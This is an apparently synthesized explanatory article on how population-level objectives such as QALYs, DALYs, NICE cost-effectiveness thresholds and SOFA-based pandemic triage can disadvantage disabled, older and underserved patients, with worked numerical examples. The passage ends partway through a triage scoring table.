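# Population-Level Objectives in Clinical AI and the Patients They Disadvantage

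## What is a population-level objective, and who can lose from one?

A population-level objective is a goal that adds up or averages outcomes over many patients, regardless of which patients benefit. Health systems adopt such goals because they cannot give every useful treatment to everyone who would benefit. A hospital short of ventilators may aim to save the most lives, and a national payer may aim to buy the most years of healthy life with a fixed budget. Clinical AI systems now do part of this work by estimating each patient's risk or likely benefit from past records, and a rule turns the estimates into decisions about who gets care. Such a rule can raise the total and still leave some patients worse off, including people who are disabled, old, young or at high genetic risk.

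### Objectives, constraints, targets and proxies

An objective function is the quantity that designers build a system to make as large or as small as possible. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, wrote one for healthcare under scarcity:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ × E[u(pᵢ, rⱼ)], subject to Σᵢ πᵢⱼ ≤ Cⱼ for every resource j

Here u(pᵢ, rⱼ) is the extra health that patient i would gain from resource j, such as a bed or a scan, compared with going without it. E marks an expected value, since nobody knows the gain in advance. The decision πᵢⱼ is 1 if the patient gets the resource and 0 if not, and Cⱼ is the number available. The formula favors larger gains over smaller ones and counts equal gains equally, regardless of how badly off a patient is to begin with, unless u is defined to account for that.

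The second half of the formula is a constraint, a condition that a system must meet even if breaking it would increase the total. This one comes from shortage, but designers can also add constraints to protect patients. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie, 2026) presents a rule for choosing who enters a scarce programme, such as one in which nurses help vulnerable patients follow their treatment plans. In simulations based on US Medicare and Medicaid data, over the longest period tested, the rule gave over 1,500 more days at home a year per 1,000 patients than a rule that ignored later consequences. The model holds the size of the population steady, so a new patient replaces each one who dies or leaves. A rule could therefore improve the average by withholding treatment from patients who add little to the total, letting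 more of them die, and gaining healthier replacements. Adelman and colleagues prevented this by capping expected mortality. But the cap applies to the death rate of the whole population, so a policy that moved deaths from one group of patients to another would still satisfy it.

A model also needs a target, the recorded variable that developers train it to predict, such as death within five years or next year's cost. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) lists several sources of targets: expert readings of an image, laboratory measurements such as the troponin level used to detect a heart attack, and values derived from a proxy. A proxy is a target that developers use in place of what they want to predict because it is easier to measure.

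These parts are found in different places in different systems. In a funding rule, most of them are explicit. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which medicines to fund. It compares a medicine's extra cost with the health it adds. Its cost-effectiveness threshold, the most a payer will normally spend to gain the equivalent of one year in full health, is now £25,000 to £35,000. In a triage protocol, which decides who is first in line when there is not enough for everyone, the objective is usually to save the most lives and the constraint is the number of beds or ventilators. Staff often rank patients by SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), a score of how badly the organs are failing, as a proxy for the chance of survival. A risk score has a target but does not specify who should get care, so a clinic supplies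 the objective when it decides to treat everyone above some cut-off.

A clinical AI system can have two population-level objectives, one in the model's training and one in the allocation rule that uses its predictions. Developers usually train a model by reducing its average error over all the records in the training data, so a group with few records has little influence on the model.

Two hospitals with equally accurate risk models could treat different patients if they used different allocation rules. Ferzana showed this by simulating 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds, with the accuracy of the risk model held fixed. Giving the places to patients with the largest estimated benefit produced 18–25% more total utility than giving them to patients whose risk passed a threshold. This is not evidence that real patients would do better, because the patients were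 simulated and the measure of utility was close to what the benefit-based rule maximised.

Some systems pursue several population-level objectives at once. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes the allocation of donor hearts through six objectives, covering clinical effectiveness, fairness, equity and ease of placement. All six, including the average miles per donor, are outcomes of the whole system rather than features of any one patient, so adding fairness does not by itself make an objective individual.

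### Lives, life-years, QALYs and DALYs

Counting lives saved gives each survivor a value of one. Life-years gained are the extra years of survival a treatment brings. The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, multiplies those years by a health-state utility, a number that rates quality of life, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Researchers often get this number by asking members of the public to value descriptions of illness.

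QALYs = Σ (years in a health state × utility of that state)

Someone who lives four years at a quality weight of 0.8 and then two at 0.5 has 3.2 + 1.0 = 4.2 QALYs. A treatment's QALY gain is the patient's total with it minus their total without it.

The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) measures lost health, so planners try to reduce it. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health, and adds together years lost to early death and healthy years lost to disability. To calculate DALYs, analysts multiply the number of deaths by the standard life expectancy at the age of death, multiply the number of people living with a condition by its disability weight, and add the two results (*The global burden of stroke attributable to high alcohol use*, 2025). Disability weights run in the opposite direction from utilities, with 0 representing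 perfect health and 1 representing death (*Effect of Respiratory Syncytial Virus on the Global Burden*, 2026).

DALYs serve mainly to compare diseases and countries. The latest Global Burden of Disease study, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), covers 204 countries and territories. The measure has always included value judgments. In *Ethical Issues in the Development of Summary Measures of Population Health Status* (1998), the philosopher Brock pointed out that its early form gave more weight to a year of life in the productive working years than to a year in the life of a small child or an old person.

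Suppose three patients will die without a treatment, and there is only enough for one. Patient A would gain 10 years at a utility of 0.9. Patient B would also gain 10 years, but at 0.6, because of a long-standing disability that the treatment doesn't affect. Patient C would gain 3 years at 0.9, perhaps because C is much older or has another illness that shortens life.

| Patient | Lives saved | Life-years gained | QALYs gained |
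|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 |

Each patient's prognosis is the same in every column, but the ranking depends on what the hospital counts. If it counts lives, it has no reason to prefer any of them and would have to use a lottery or a queue. If it counts life-years, A and B tie and C comes last. If it counts QALYs, B also ranks below A.

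A funding rule can produce the same ranking. Suppose A, B and C are groups of patients, and the treatment costs £200,000 per patient, an invented figure. One QALY then costs about £22,000 in group A, £33,000 in group B and £74,000 in group C. The first figure is below NICE's current range, the second is within it, where funding is open to debate, and the third is more than twice the upper limit. NICE's committees consider other factors too, but group C would start at a large disadvantage.

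Addition also lets many small gains outweigh one large one. On the Health Utilities Index, a standard scale that Brock examined, needing equipment such as glasses or a hearing aid has a utility of 0.95. Removing that need for a year in 20 otherwise healthy people gains 20 × 0.05 = 1 QALY, the same as keeping one person alive and in full health for a year. Brock doubted that the people who supplied the valuations had meant to treat these outcomes as equal.

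### Why health systems count totals at all

Even if a health service refused to add up outcomes, a fixed budget would still mean that money spent on one treatment is unavailable for other patients' care. Economists call the health those patients lose the opportunity cost. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) estimated it for 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The drugs gave 19.8 million patients a total of 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. The UK health department estimates that existing NHS services produce one QALY for roughly £15,000. At that rate, the same money could have produced 5 million QALYs, so the drugs left the population about 1.25 million QALYs worse off.

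That result depends on the £15,000 figure for existing services. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so they would have broken even if existing services had cost the same. Other estimates for existing services are even lower. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, put the figure at about £13,000.

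Their editorial attacked the government's decision to raise the threshold from £20,000–£30,000, which NICE expects to allow three to five more medicines a year. They cited an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would displace enough care to cause around 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. This estimate seems to be at the high end, since it implies that the NHS loses a QALY for every £8,300 or so it diverts. At £13,000 per QALY, the loss would still be about 77,000 QALYs. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues call such losses "diffuse, invisible and politically silent". Patients who would gain from a new drug often know who they are, but most people whose scan or operation is delayed because of it don't know they have been affected.

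Health systems sometimes deliberately choose a smaller total health gain. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE can accept costs as high as £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, and *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (2021) calculated that each QALY gained at those prices probably displaces 6 to 60 elsewhere. There may be good reasons for that choice, but without counting QALYs nobody could say how much health other patients lose. Whether the largest total is also the fairest is a separate dispute. Norman Daniels, in the Institute of Medicine's *Summarizing Population Health* (1998), objected that cost-effectiveness analysis gives no priority to the sickest.

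### Four ways a patient can lose

Patient B loses because the objective puts a lower value on B's outcome. B would live exactly as long as A and may want those years just as much, but each of B's years counts as 0.6 in the sum. The age weights in the early DALY worked similarly, discounting a year according to when in life it fell.

C is at a disadvantage because C is predicted to gain fewer years than A, although the utility of each year is the same, 0.9. That prediction can be correct and still reflect an injustice. Brock noted that some groups have shorter life expectancies largely because of deprivation, and argued that giving less value to saving their lives would compound the injustice.

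Patient D is as ill as anyone but rarely manages to see a doctor, and loses if the target mismeasures need. The best-known case is a model that predicts the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) explains that Black patients in the United States typically have lower costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care, so the model understates their needs. Diagnoses can also mislead. According to *Predictably unequal* (2020), recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer are too high in affluent communities compared with underserved ones, because doctors find more of these cancers where they look more often. A model trained on those records could direct still more screening to people who already get plenty of it, and next year's records would then seem to confirm the difference in rates.

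Patient E may lose even when the model's target is sound, because the model predicts less accurately for people like E. One cause is limited data. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (2024) warns of training sets that do not adequately represent the population a model will serve. Another cause is reliance on the wrong predictors. The bias checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis helped to predict stroke. Both have little to do with strokes but are signs that a person uses a lot of healthcare, so the model may perform differently for people who use little. Poor records can also make the problem hard to measure. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) reports that in standard chest X-ray datasets the labels are least reliable for the oldest patients. Random labeling mistakes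 can make a model look worse than it is for that group, because some of its apparent errors are errors in the labels.

B and C would still lose even if the hospital could predict perfectly the length and quality of life each patient would gain. Their loss is a trade-off in which the system gives up their benefit for a larger one elsewhere, as it was designed to do. D and E lose because of errors, which better targets or better data can reduce. For D, the target has to change, because even a perfect forecast of next year's cost would leave D no better off.

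The two kinds of loss differ in how correcting them affects the total. Moving the treatment from A to B lowers the total by 3 QALYs. If D or E would really have gained more than the patient who got the place, correcting the mistake raises it. Errors are therefore the easier case, because someone who wants the most health overall and someone who wants fairness for D have the same reason to fix them. They may disagree about B and C, and improving the model will not settle that disagreement, though changing the measure may. B's disadvantage disappears if the hospital counts life-years, but C's remains unless it counts only lives.

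It can be hard to tell which kind of loss a patient has suffered. *Predictably unequal* gives the example of intensive care, where a model trained on records from many hospitals may help doctors judge whether further treatment is futile. Some of those hospitals treat less aggressively or provide poorer care, and more of their patients die. The model can then assign a higher chance of death to the type of patient those hospitals usually see. Such a patient looks like C, someone with little to gain. If doctors withdraw treatment because of the score, the patient dies, and the death appears in the data as a correct prediction.

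## How do quality-adjusted life-years count against disabled and older people?

Patients A and B would live equally long, but B ranked lower because each year of B's life had a utility of only 0.6. In real decisions, a utility like this usually comes from a questionnaire and a survey, and most of the people who answer the survey are not the people whose lives the utility is used to value.

### Where utilities come from

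In England and many other countries, the questionnaire is the EQ-5D. Patients use it to rate themselves in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original 1990 version has three answers for each area, which makes 3⁵ = 243 health states. A 2009 version has five answers for each area, which makes 3,125.

A value set then converts each state into a utility. Researchers often produce one using the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a health state and finds out how many years in full health a person would consider as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers seven would give up three years to avoid the state, so its utility is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. A state that people consider worse than being dead gets a negative number. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues,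 2026) presents the latest UK value set. The researchers interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 states and used a statistical model to estimate utilities for the others.

Under the previous UK value set, which dates from interviews in 1993, someone with extreme mobility problems and no other difficulty lost 0.081 for being in less than full health, 0.314 for the mobility problem and 0.269 because one answer was "extreme", leaving a score of 0.336 out of 1. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) point out in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the 0.269 deduction applied to 211 of the 243 health states. The old questionnaire also had no accurate mobility answer for wheelchair users who got around well, because its worst answer was "confined to bed" and the next was "some problems in walking about".

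NICE wants utilities to reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the public. The usual defence is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may come to need it. But most of the public have never lived in the health states they are valuing, and people who have lived in them often rate them higher. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that just over half of the people with serious and lasting disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent, a finding they called the disability paradox.

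There are several explanations for why non-disabled people rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do. People who imagine a disability tend to think about the day it begins, while those who have it think about an ordinary day years later, when they have learned new ways of doing things and perhaps taken up different goals. Non-disabled people may also overlook how much of life a disability leaves untouched. A less comfortable possibility is that some disabled people have lowered their expectations. Someone who rates their life highly can still badly want a treatment.

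Using disabled people's own ratings would not always help them. Suppose the public gives a condition a utility of 0.5 and people who live with it give it 0.8. Using the higher figure raises the value of saving the life of someone with the condition from 0.5 to 0.8 QALYs a year, but it lowers the value of curing the condition from 0.5 to 0.2 QALYs a year.

### Double jeopardy

In the 1980s the philosopher John Harris objected that QALYs put disabled people in "double jeopardy". They already live with the disadvantages of their disability. Those disadvantages give their years a low utility, which then lowers their priority for life-saving treatment.

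The arithmetic is easier to follow if the QALY gain is split in two. Say a patient would live T₀ years at utility u₀ without treatment, and T₁ years at utility u₁ with it. Then:

QALY gain = (u₁ − u₀) × T₀ + u₁ × (T₁ − T₀)

The first part of the QALY gain is the improvement in years that the patient would have lived anyway. A low starting utility doesn't reduce this part and can allow a larger gain, since a treatment that raises utility from 0.4 to 0.7 gains three times as much per year as one that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. The second part is the extra years of life, each counted at the patient's utility after treatment. If a treatment saves a patient's life without affecting a disability, the disability reduces the value assigned to each added year.

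In the National Council on Disability's *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), disability rights advocate Ari Ne'eman explained that if a mobility impairment has a weight of 0.5, a year of life for someone with that impairment counts as half a year for a non-disabled person. Economists often answer that utilities measure the value of health states, not of people. That is a fair description when a drug moves someone from one state to another, but it is less convincing when a treatment saves a life, because the treatment cannot give a disabled patient an extra year without the disability.

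Peter Singer and three colleagues argued in reply to Harris in 1995 that people who did not know whether they would turn out to be disabled would choose a rule that maximises QALYs, since it would give each of them the best prospects. This argument works only if the utilities are accurate. If the public underrates life with a disability, B's low ranking is partly a mistake, and better evidence about disabled people's lives would correct it. But B would still rank below A if the accurate figure were below 0.9.

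### How age enters the sum

The QALY formula has no term for age, but older patients usually gain fewer QALYs because, like patient C, they have fewer years left for a treatment to save. Suppose the same operation would give a 30-year-old another 50 years in full health and an 80-year-old another 8. Those are gains of 50 and 8 QALYs. Analysts normally discount future years, as they do future money, which narrows the gap. At 3% a year, the gains fall to about 26 and 7.

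Age can also affect the utility. In 28 of the 39 NICE decisions that Biz and colleagues studied, the models adjusted or capped utilities to match those of the general population of the same age and sex. Average utility falls with age, so a year saved at 85 can count for less than a year saved at 40, even if neither patient has any other illness. Treatments that work quickly and mainly improve quality of life, such as cataract surgery, disadvantage older patients less.

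The early DALY went further, with an explicit formula for its age weights:

weight at age x = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The age weight was highest at 25, where a year counted as about 1.53, compared with 0.68 at age 5 and 0.71 at age 70. The designers reasoned that children and old people depend on adults in between, so illness in those years also harms people other than the patient. Many critics found the weights unfair, and the Global Burden of Disease study dropped them in its 2010 edition. Age still affects DALYs through life expectancy.

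### Oregon's list

Oregon was the first big test of whether a US state could use such measures to decide what public insurance covers. In 1989 it chose to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line. It set up a commission to rank treatments so that it could pay for the expansion by covering fewer of them.

The commission's first list, in 1990, ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost per unit of health gained. The unit, much like a QALY, was the expected change in a quality-of-life score multiplied by how long the change would last. The scores drew on a telephone survey in which about 1,000 Oregonians rated descriptions of symptoms and limitations. Among the embarrassing results, dental caps ranked just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill, because caps were so cheap that a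 small benefit was enough to rank them higher.

After that, the commission abandoned the cost formula. For its 1991 list, it sorted 709 pairs into 17 broad categories, ordered the pairs within each category largely by expected benefit, and then moved many by hand. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587. Quality of life still affected the ranking. The survey scores influenced the order within categories, and treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery were in a higher category than those that prevented death but left a lasting impairment.

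Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. In August 1992 the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it, saying the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. His department argued that the list depended heavily on the idea that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's, and that the survey had turned stereotypes about disability into numbers. It also objected that the state would fund liver transplants for some patients with cirrhosis but not when alcohol had caused the disease.

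Oregon took out the survey scores and ranked treatments again, mainly by how well they prevented death, but also by cost and the commissioners' judgement. President Clinton's administration asked for more changes before approving the plan in March 1993, and the plan began in February 1994. The state could still decline to pay for treatments low on the list. No court ruled on the 1992 refusal, so it is evidence of how one administration understood the Act but did not settle the legal question.

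### A free drug that still costs too much

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that begins in childhood. Patients lose the ability to walk, later the use of their arms, and die young from heart and lung failure. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, built a model of the disease in which median life expectancy was 24 years. Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues (2026) reproduced that model in *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* and used it to value three hypothetical treatments.

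The model's utilities are 0.73 for children in the early walking stage and 0.64 for those about to lose the ability to walk. Utility then drops to 0.21 after that loss and to 0.18 in the last stage. Losing the ability to walk therefore lowers utility by 0.43, although patients at that point can generally still write, feed themselves, use a computer and go to school. Losing those abilities later lowers it by only 0.03.

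Each hypothetical treatment lasted ten years. The first paused both physical decline and the risk of death during that time. The second paused the decline but left the length of life unchanged. The third only delayed death, so all the extra years fell in the last stage. The table gives the highest cost-effective price for a year of each treatment, for 5-year-olds who can still walk, at a threshold of $100,000 per QALY.

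| What the treatment delays | QALYs gained | Change in other care costs | Highest yearly price, using QALYs | Highest yearly price, using evLYG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and death | 4.62 | +$81,317 | $18,911 | $33,359 |
| Decline only | 3.38 | −$109,694 | $29,338 | $29,338 |
| Death only | 0.88 | +$218,901 | −$6,506 | $9,739 |

The negative price means that a health payer following the model should refuse the drug that delays death even if it were free. The drug adds 4.88 years of life after discounting. At a utility of 0.18, those years equal 0.88 QALYs, worth $88,000 at this threshold, but other care in those years costs $218,901. Even if free, the drug was not cost-effective at $200,000 per QALY, the highest threshold in the study. It would break even at about $249,000 per QALY.

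Dependence on expensive care also counts against a patient, separately from the disability weight. Each added year brings about $45,000 in care costs, so at a threshold of $100,000 even a free treatment is cost-effective only if the added years have a utility above 0.45. If care cost twice as much, the utility would have to be above 0.9. Replacing the public's ratings with disabled people's own would not remove this effect.

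Sedita and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the equal value of life-years gained (evLYG), which values every added year equally regardless of disability, in this case at 0.851, the average utility of the US population. The gain from delaying death rose from 0.88 to 4.15, and the drug became cost-effective at thresholds of $100,000 and above. At a $50,000 threshold, it was still not cost-effective at any price because of the care costs. The result for the drug that delayed only decline did not change, because that drug added no years.

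The study's results were worse for 13-year-olds who could no longer walk. A drug that delayed both decline and death gained them 1.32 QALYs, less than a third of the gain for the 5-year-olds, and was not cost-effective at any price at the $100,000 threshold. Delaying decline alone gained them 0.13, so keeping the use of their arms for up to ten more years counted for very little in the model. The same team had already found in a 2024 study that a similar hypothetical treatment had a much lower value for patients who could not walk. With evLYG, the drug that delayed both decline and death was worth up to $20,526 a year for the 13-year-olds.

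Sedita and colleagues conclude that, for both groups of patients, delaying decline alone is worth more than delaying decline and death together, at every threshold in their main analysis. This is true of the price per year, but not always of the total price, because patients who live longer also take the drug for longer. For 5-year-olds at $100,000 per QALY, multiplying the yearly price by the years of life in the model gives about $448,000 for delaying decline alone and $381,000 for delaying both, so the finding holds. At $200,000 per QALY, the totals are about $786,000 and $843,000, and the order reverses. At that threshold, the apparent penalty for living longer comes from quoting the price by the year.

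Three of the five authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells Duchenne drugs, and the other two have consulted for it. A measure that valued survival more highly would support higher prices for such drugs. Anyone can check the arithmetic, which follows from ICER's own inputs, but the authors chose a disease whose very low utilities suit their argument. They acknowledge that a drug that only delays death may be clinically unrealistic.

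They also cite evidence about what people want. In a US survey experiment, the public ranked life expectancy and symptom burden as the most important considerations in setting treatment priorities. Another study found that parents and other carers of people with Duchenne valued a treatment that added two or five years of life over one that added none. Neither result shows how far the public would favour those extra years at the expense of other patients.

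### When disabled patients gain more

Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) studied other diseases in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?* and came to a more reassuring conclusion. They first compared disabled and non-disabled patients in five theoretical scenarios in which treatment had different effects on quality of life or survival. The differences in QALYs gained depended on how much utility and length of life changed, and did not consistently favor the non-disabled group. They then searched a registry of published cost-effectiveness analyses for studies of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11 analyses they found, the disabled subgroup gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a "dominant" result, meaning that the treatment improved health and saved money.

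Both studies can be right, because one tests gains in quality of life and the other tests gains in length of life. Rheumatoid arthritis drugs mostly relieve pain and preserve movement. If one raises severely disabled patients' quality weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for 20 years, each gains 4 QALYs, while patients with mild disease who go from 0.8 to 0.9 over the same period gain 2. The hypothetical Duchenne drug delays death without improving quality of life, so each year it adds counts as only 0.18 QALYs.

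The Duchenne model contains both effects. Delaying decline gained the 5-year-olds 3.38 QALYs without extending their lives, mostly because the model assigns a low utility to life after children lose the ability to walk. If that utility were 0.5 instead of 0.21, saving the lives of teenagers who can't walk would count for more than twice as much, but a drug that kept younger children walking would lose much of its value.

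Ma and colleagues say their conclusion is limited to the scenarios and diseases they examined. These limits matter because disability in the three diseases often results from the illness under treatment, so treating the illness can reduce it, but treatment would not change patient B's disability. With only eleven analyses, a result of 9 out of 11 would also be consistent with a true share anywhere from about half to nearly all, even if the analyses were a random sample. They were not, because researchers publish subgroup results only when they have decided to look for them.

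Comparing QALY gains between groups can also miss discounting for disability, because a disabled subgroup can gain more QALYs than other patients even when its extra years of life are discounted. Detecting this would require recalculating each result with the added years valued equally, as Sedita and colleagues did, and counting how many funding decisions changed.

### The argument in the United States

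The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency that advises the US president and Congress, sided with the critics in November 2019 and asked Congress to prohibit Medicare and Medicaid from using QALYs. US law already prevented some federal agencies from using QALYs for coverage decisions, but other agencies used them often. The Council also worried that private insurers were increasingly relying on ICER's reports, though it acknowledged little public evidence of how insurers used them.

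The Council based its case on interviews with advocates, bioethicists and others, on philosophers' arguments, and on patients' difficulties in getting drugs in countries that use QALYs. The last is the weakest evidence. For example, the Council noted that lung cancer patients do worse in the United Kingdom than in the United States, but survival depends on many things besides drug funding, including how early doctors find the cancer. The Council's covering letter also stated that QALY-based programmes had been found to violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. In the best-known example, Oregon, the health department made that finding.

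The National Council on Disability recommended alternatives such as multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a payer lists a treatment's benefits and weights each one separately. It conceded that these methods can also discriminate if used carelessly, and that none of them does everything a QALY does.

ICER replied on the day the report came out. It agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate against disabled people, but said that throwing out measures of quality of life would mean ignoring patients' own experience. It accused the Council of misrepresenting the method and its history, and of assuming that whatever price a manufacturer sets is fair. ICER blamed high drug prices for keeping patients from treatment, and said they do most harm to disabled people, who often need more care.

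ICER's point about prices is sound for a drug that costs too much for what it does, since the manufacturer can lower the price and patients can then get it. It does not apply to the Duchenne example, where no price is low enough. The Council's proposal would leave payers without a measure of quality of life, and so without a standard way to credit a drug that relieves pain or preserves movement but adds no years. Many of the people who need such drugs are disabled.

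### England's rules in 2026

NICE applies the higher threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY to new and ongoing appraisals of medicines. It will not automatically reopen old refusals, though a company can ask for a new appraisal if it has good reason. When the government announced the change, NICE was already recommending 91% of the medicines it evaluated (NICE, 2025). In November 2026 the drug industry's trade body said the increase could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026). That figure leaves out patients who lose other care because the money goes to these medicines instead.

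NICE also gives extra weight to severe conditions. Its committees compare the future QALYs expected for people with a condition to those expected for similar people without it. If the condition takes away at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85% of them, the committee multiplies the QALYs gained from treatment by 1.2. The multiplier is 1.7 for a loss of at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95%. A medicine with the higher weight can therefore cost up to £59,500 (£35,000 × 1.7) per unweighted QALY and stay within the normal range. The percentage test matters to older people because someone who would have only 5 QALYs left without the condition cannot lose 12.

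The severity weight offsets only part of the disadvantage that double jeopardy describes. It depends on the condition that the medicine treats, so patient B's separate disability would not increase it. The weight would also be too small to make the drug that only delays death in Duchenne cost-effective. A multiplier of 1.7 would raise the 0.88 QALYs to 1.5, worth about $150,000 at the threshold used above, but the added care would still cost $218,901.

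The third change is the new value set for the five-answer version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L. Its average utility across all health states is 0.322, compared with 0.137 in the old set. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, although better survey methods and the extra answers explain part of the difference. The increase is largest for the most severe states, which should please critics who thought the old numbers undervalued disabled people's lives.

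Assigning higher utilities to disabling health states makes many treatments for those conditions look worse. If the utility of a severe state rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and that of a milder one from 0.7 to 0.8, an extra year in the severe state counts for more than before, but moving a patient from the severe state to the milder one gains 0.2 instead of 0.3. Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they put new utilities into the models behind 39 NICE decisions.

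| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, life extended | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, life not extended | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The medicines in the last row, which treat conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, plaque psoriasis and sleep apnoea, all became less cost-effective. The higher threshold makes up for only part of the loss. A medicine that cost £25,000 per QALY under the old values would cost about £39,700 after the median increase, moving it from the middle of the old threshold range to above the top of the new one.

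NICE (2026) expects the effect on patients to be smaller than these percentages suggest. Most medicines in that group produce very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut can greatly reduce the cost per QALY. Based on confidential pricing data, NICE expects no significant harm to access. Outsiders cannot check these data, and 11 decisions are too few to predict what will happen to the next medicine. Companies also may not agree to the price cuts.

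In the equality assessment for its *Modular update* (2026), NICE expects a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people. It acknowledges that this could be indirect discrimination, in which a rule that names no group disproportionately disadvantages one. The conditions it lists include multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and Duchenne, because recent medicines for them improved quality of life without extending life. A Duchenne drug that extended life could benefit from the same change. People with cancer, which also counts as a disability under UK equality law, are likely to gain.

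The new values can also lower the severity weight, because patients whose condition is rated less severe are counted as losing fewer QALYs to it and may fall below a cut-off. This happened in only 2 of the 57 decisions that analysts tested for NICE. One of the two concerned children with spinal muscular atrophy, also an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Their treatment's multiplier fell from 1.7 to 1.2, which alone would cut the weighted gain by 29%.

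NICE defends the change by saying that it measures what the public values more accurately and applies equally to every condition. To limit the harm, it plans to brief and train its committees, remind them that they can be flexible when a treatment reduces health inequalities, and let them accept other questionnaires where the EQ-5D works badly. None of this changes the standard calculation, so affected patients will depend on how committees use their discretion.

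NICE had adopted the new values by late August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the industry trade body. Lamb warned that the values could restrict access to some medicines and called for careful monitoring. They apply only to evaluations that begin after NICE updated its manuals, so it will take time to see which patients they affect.

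## What happened when pandemic triage rules aimed to save the most lives?

Many US states and hospitals had made saving the most lives the objective of their crisis standards of care, the plans that say who gets a ventilator or an intensive care bed when there are too few. In the spring of 2020, disability groups examined these plans and found that several excluded or gave lower priority to people who might well have survived with treatment. Most of their complaints were about the rules as written, because few hospitals had yet had to use them.

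### How a protocol ranks patients

Triage protocols often begin with exclusion criteria, conditions that give a patient the lowest priority for a ventilator or rule one out altogether. The State of Alabama's *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010) included burns to more than 60% of the body, cancer that had spread, and kidney failure requiring dialysis.

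Staff then score the remaining patients, usually with SOFA, which gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, circulation, the brain and the kidneys. Totals run from 0 to 24, with higher totals meaning worse organ failure. Protocols sort the totals into bands, which Walsh, Zhu and colleagues compared in *Simulating crisis triage* (2026). New York's 2015 guideline gives first priority to patients with a SOFA score of 7 or less, second priority to those with 8 to 11, and lowest priority to those above 11. A University of Pittsburgh protocol converts the score into 1 to 4 priority points, and patients with the fewest points come first.

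Some protocols add points for long-term conditions. In the version of the Pittsburgh protocol that Walsh and colleagues modelled, a severe condition such as advanced dementia adds 4 points. A patient with mild organ failure and advanced dementia therefore has 5 points (1 + 4) and ranks behind a patient with the worst organ failure and no such condition, who has 4.

New York breaks ties between patients by lottery. The Pittsburgh protocol gives priority to the younger age group, starting with people under 40, and uses a lottery only if patients are still tied. Under most protocols, staff reassess patients who are already on ventilators. Alabama's plan set reassessments at 48 and 120 hours. A hospital that had run out of ventilators could then take them from patients who had not responded or who had a condition on the exclusion list. If that was not enough, its leaders could add restrictions,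 possibly including age limits.

### When a stable disability adds points

The brain part of SOFA comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. The maximum score of 15 adds nothing to SOFA. Someone with cerebral palsy who has never spoken but is fully alert and follows instructions scores 4 + 1 + 6 = 11, which adds 2 SOFA points. If the person understands instructions but cannot control their limbs well enough to follow them, the coma score can drop to 9 or lower, which adds at least 3.

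Chronic kidney disease has a similar effect. SOFA scores kidney function by the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. A level of 4 mg/dL adds 3 points, whether the kidneys have just failed or the patient has lived with that level for years.

Suppose three patients have the same pneumonia, and it accounts for 5 SOFA points in each of them.

| Patient | SOFA score | New York priority | Pittsburgh priority points |
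|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier condition | 5 | First | 1 |
| Has never spoken | 5 + 2 = 7 | First | 2 |
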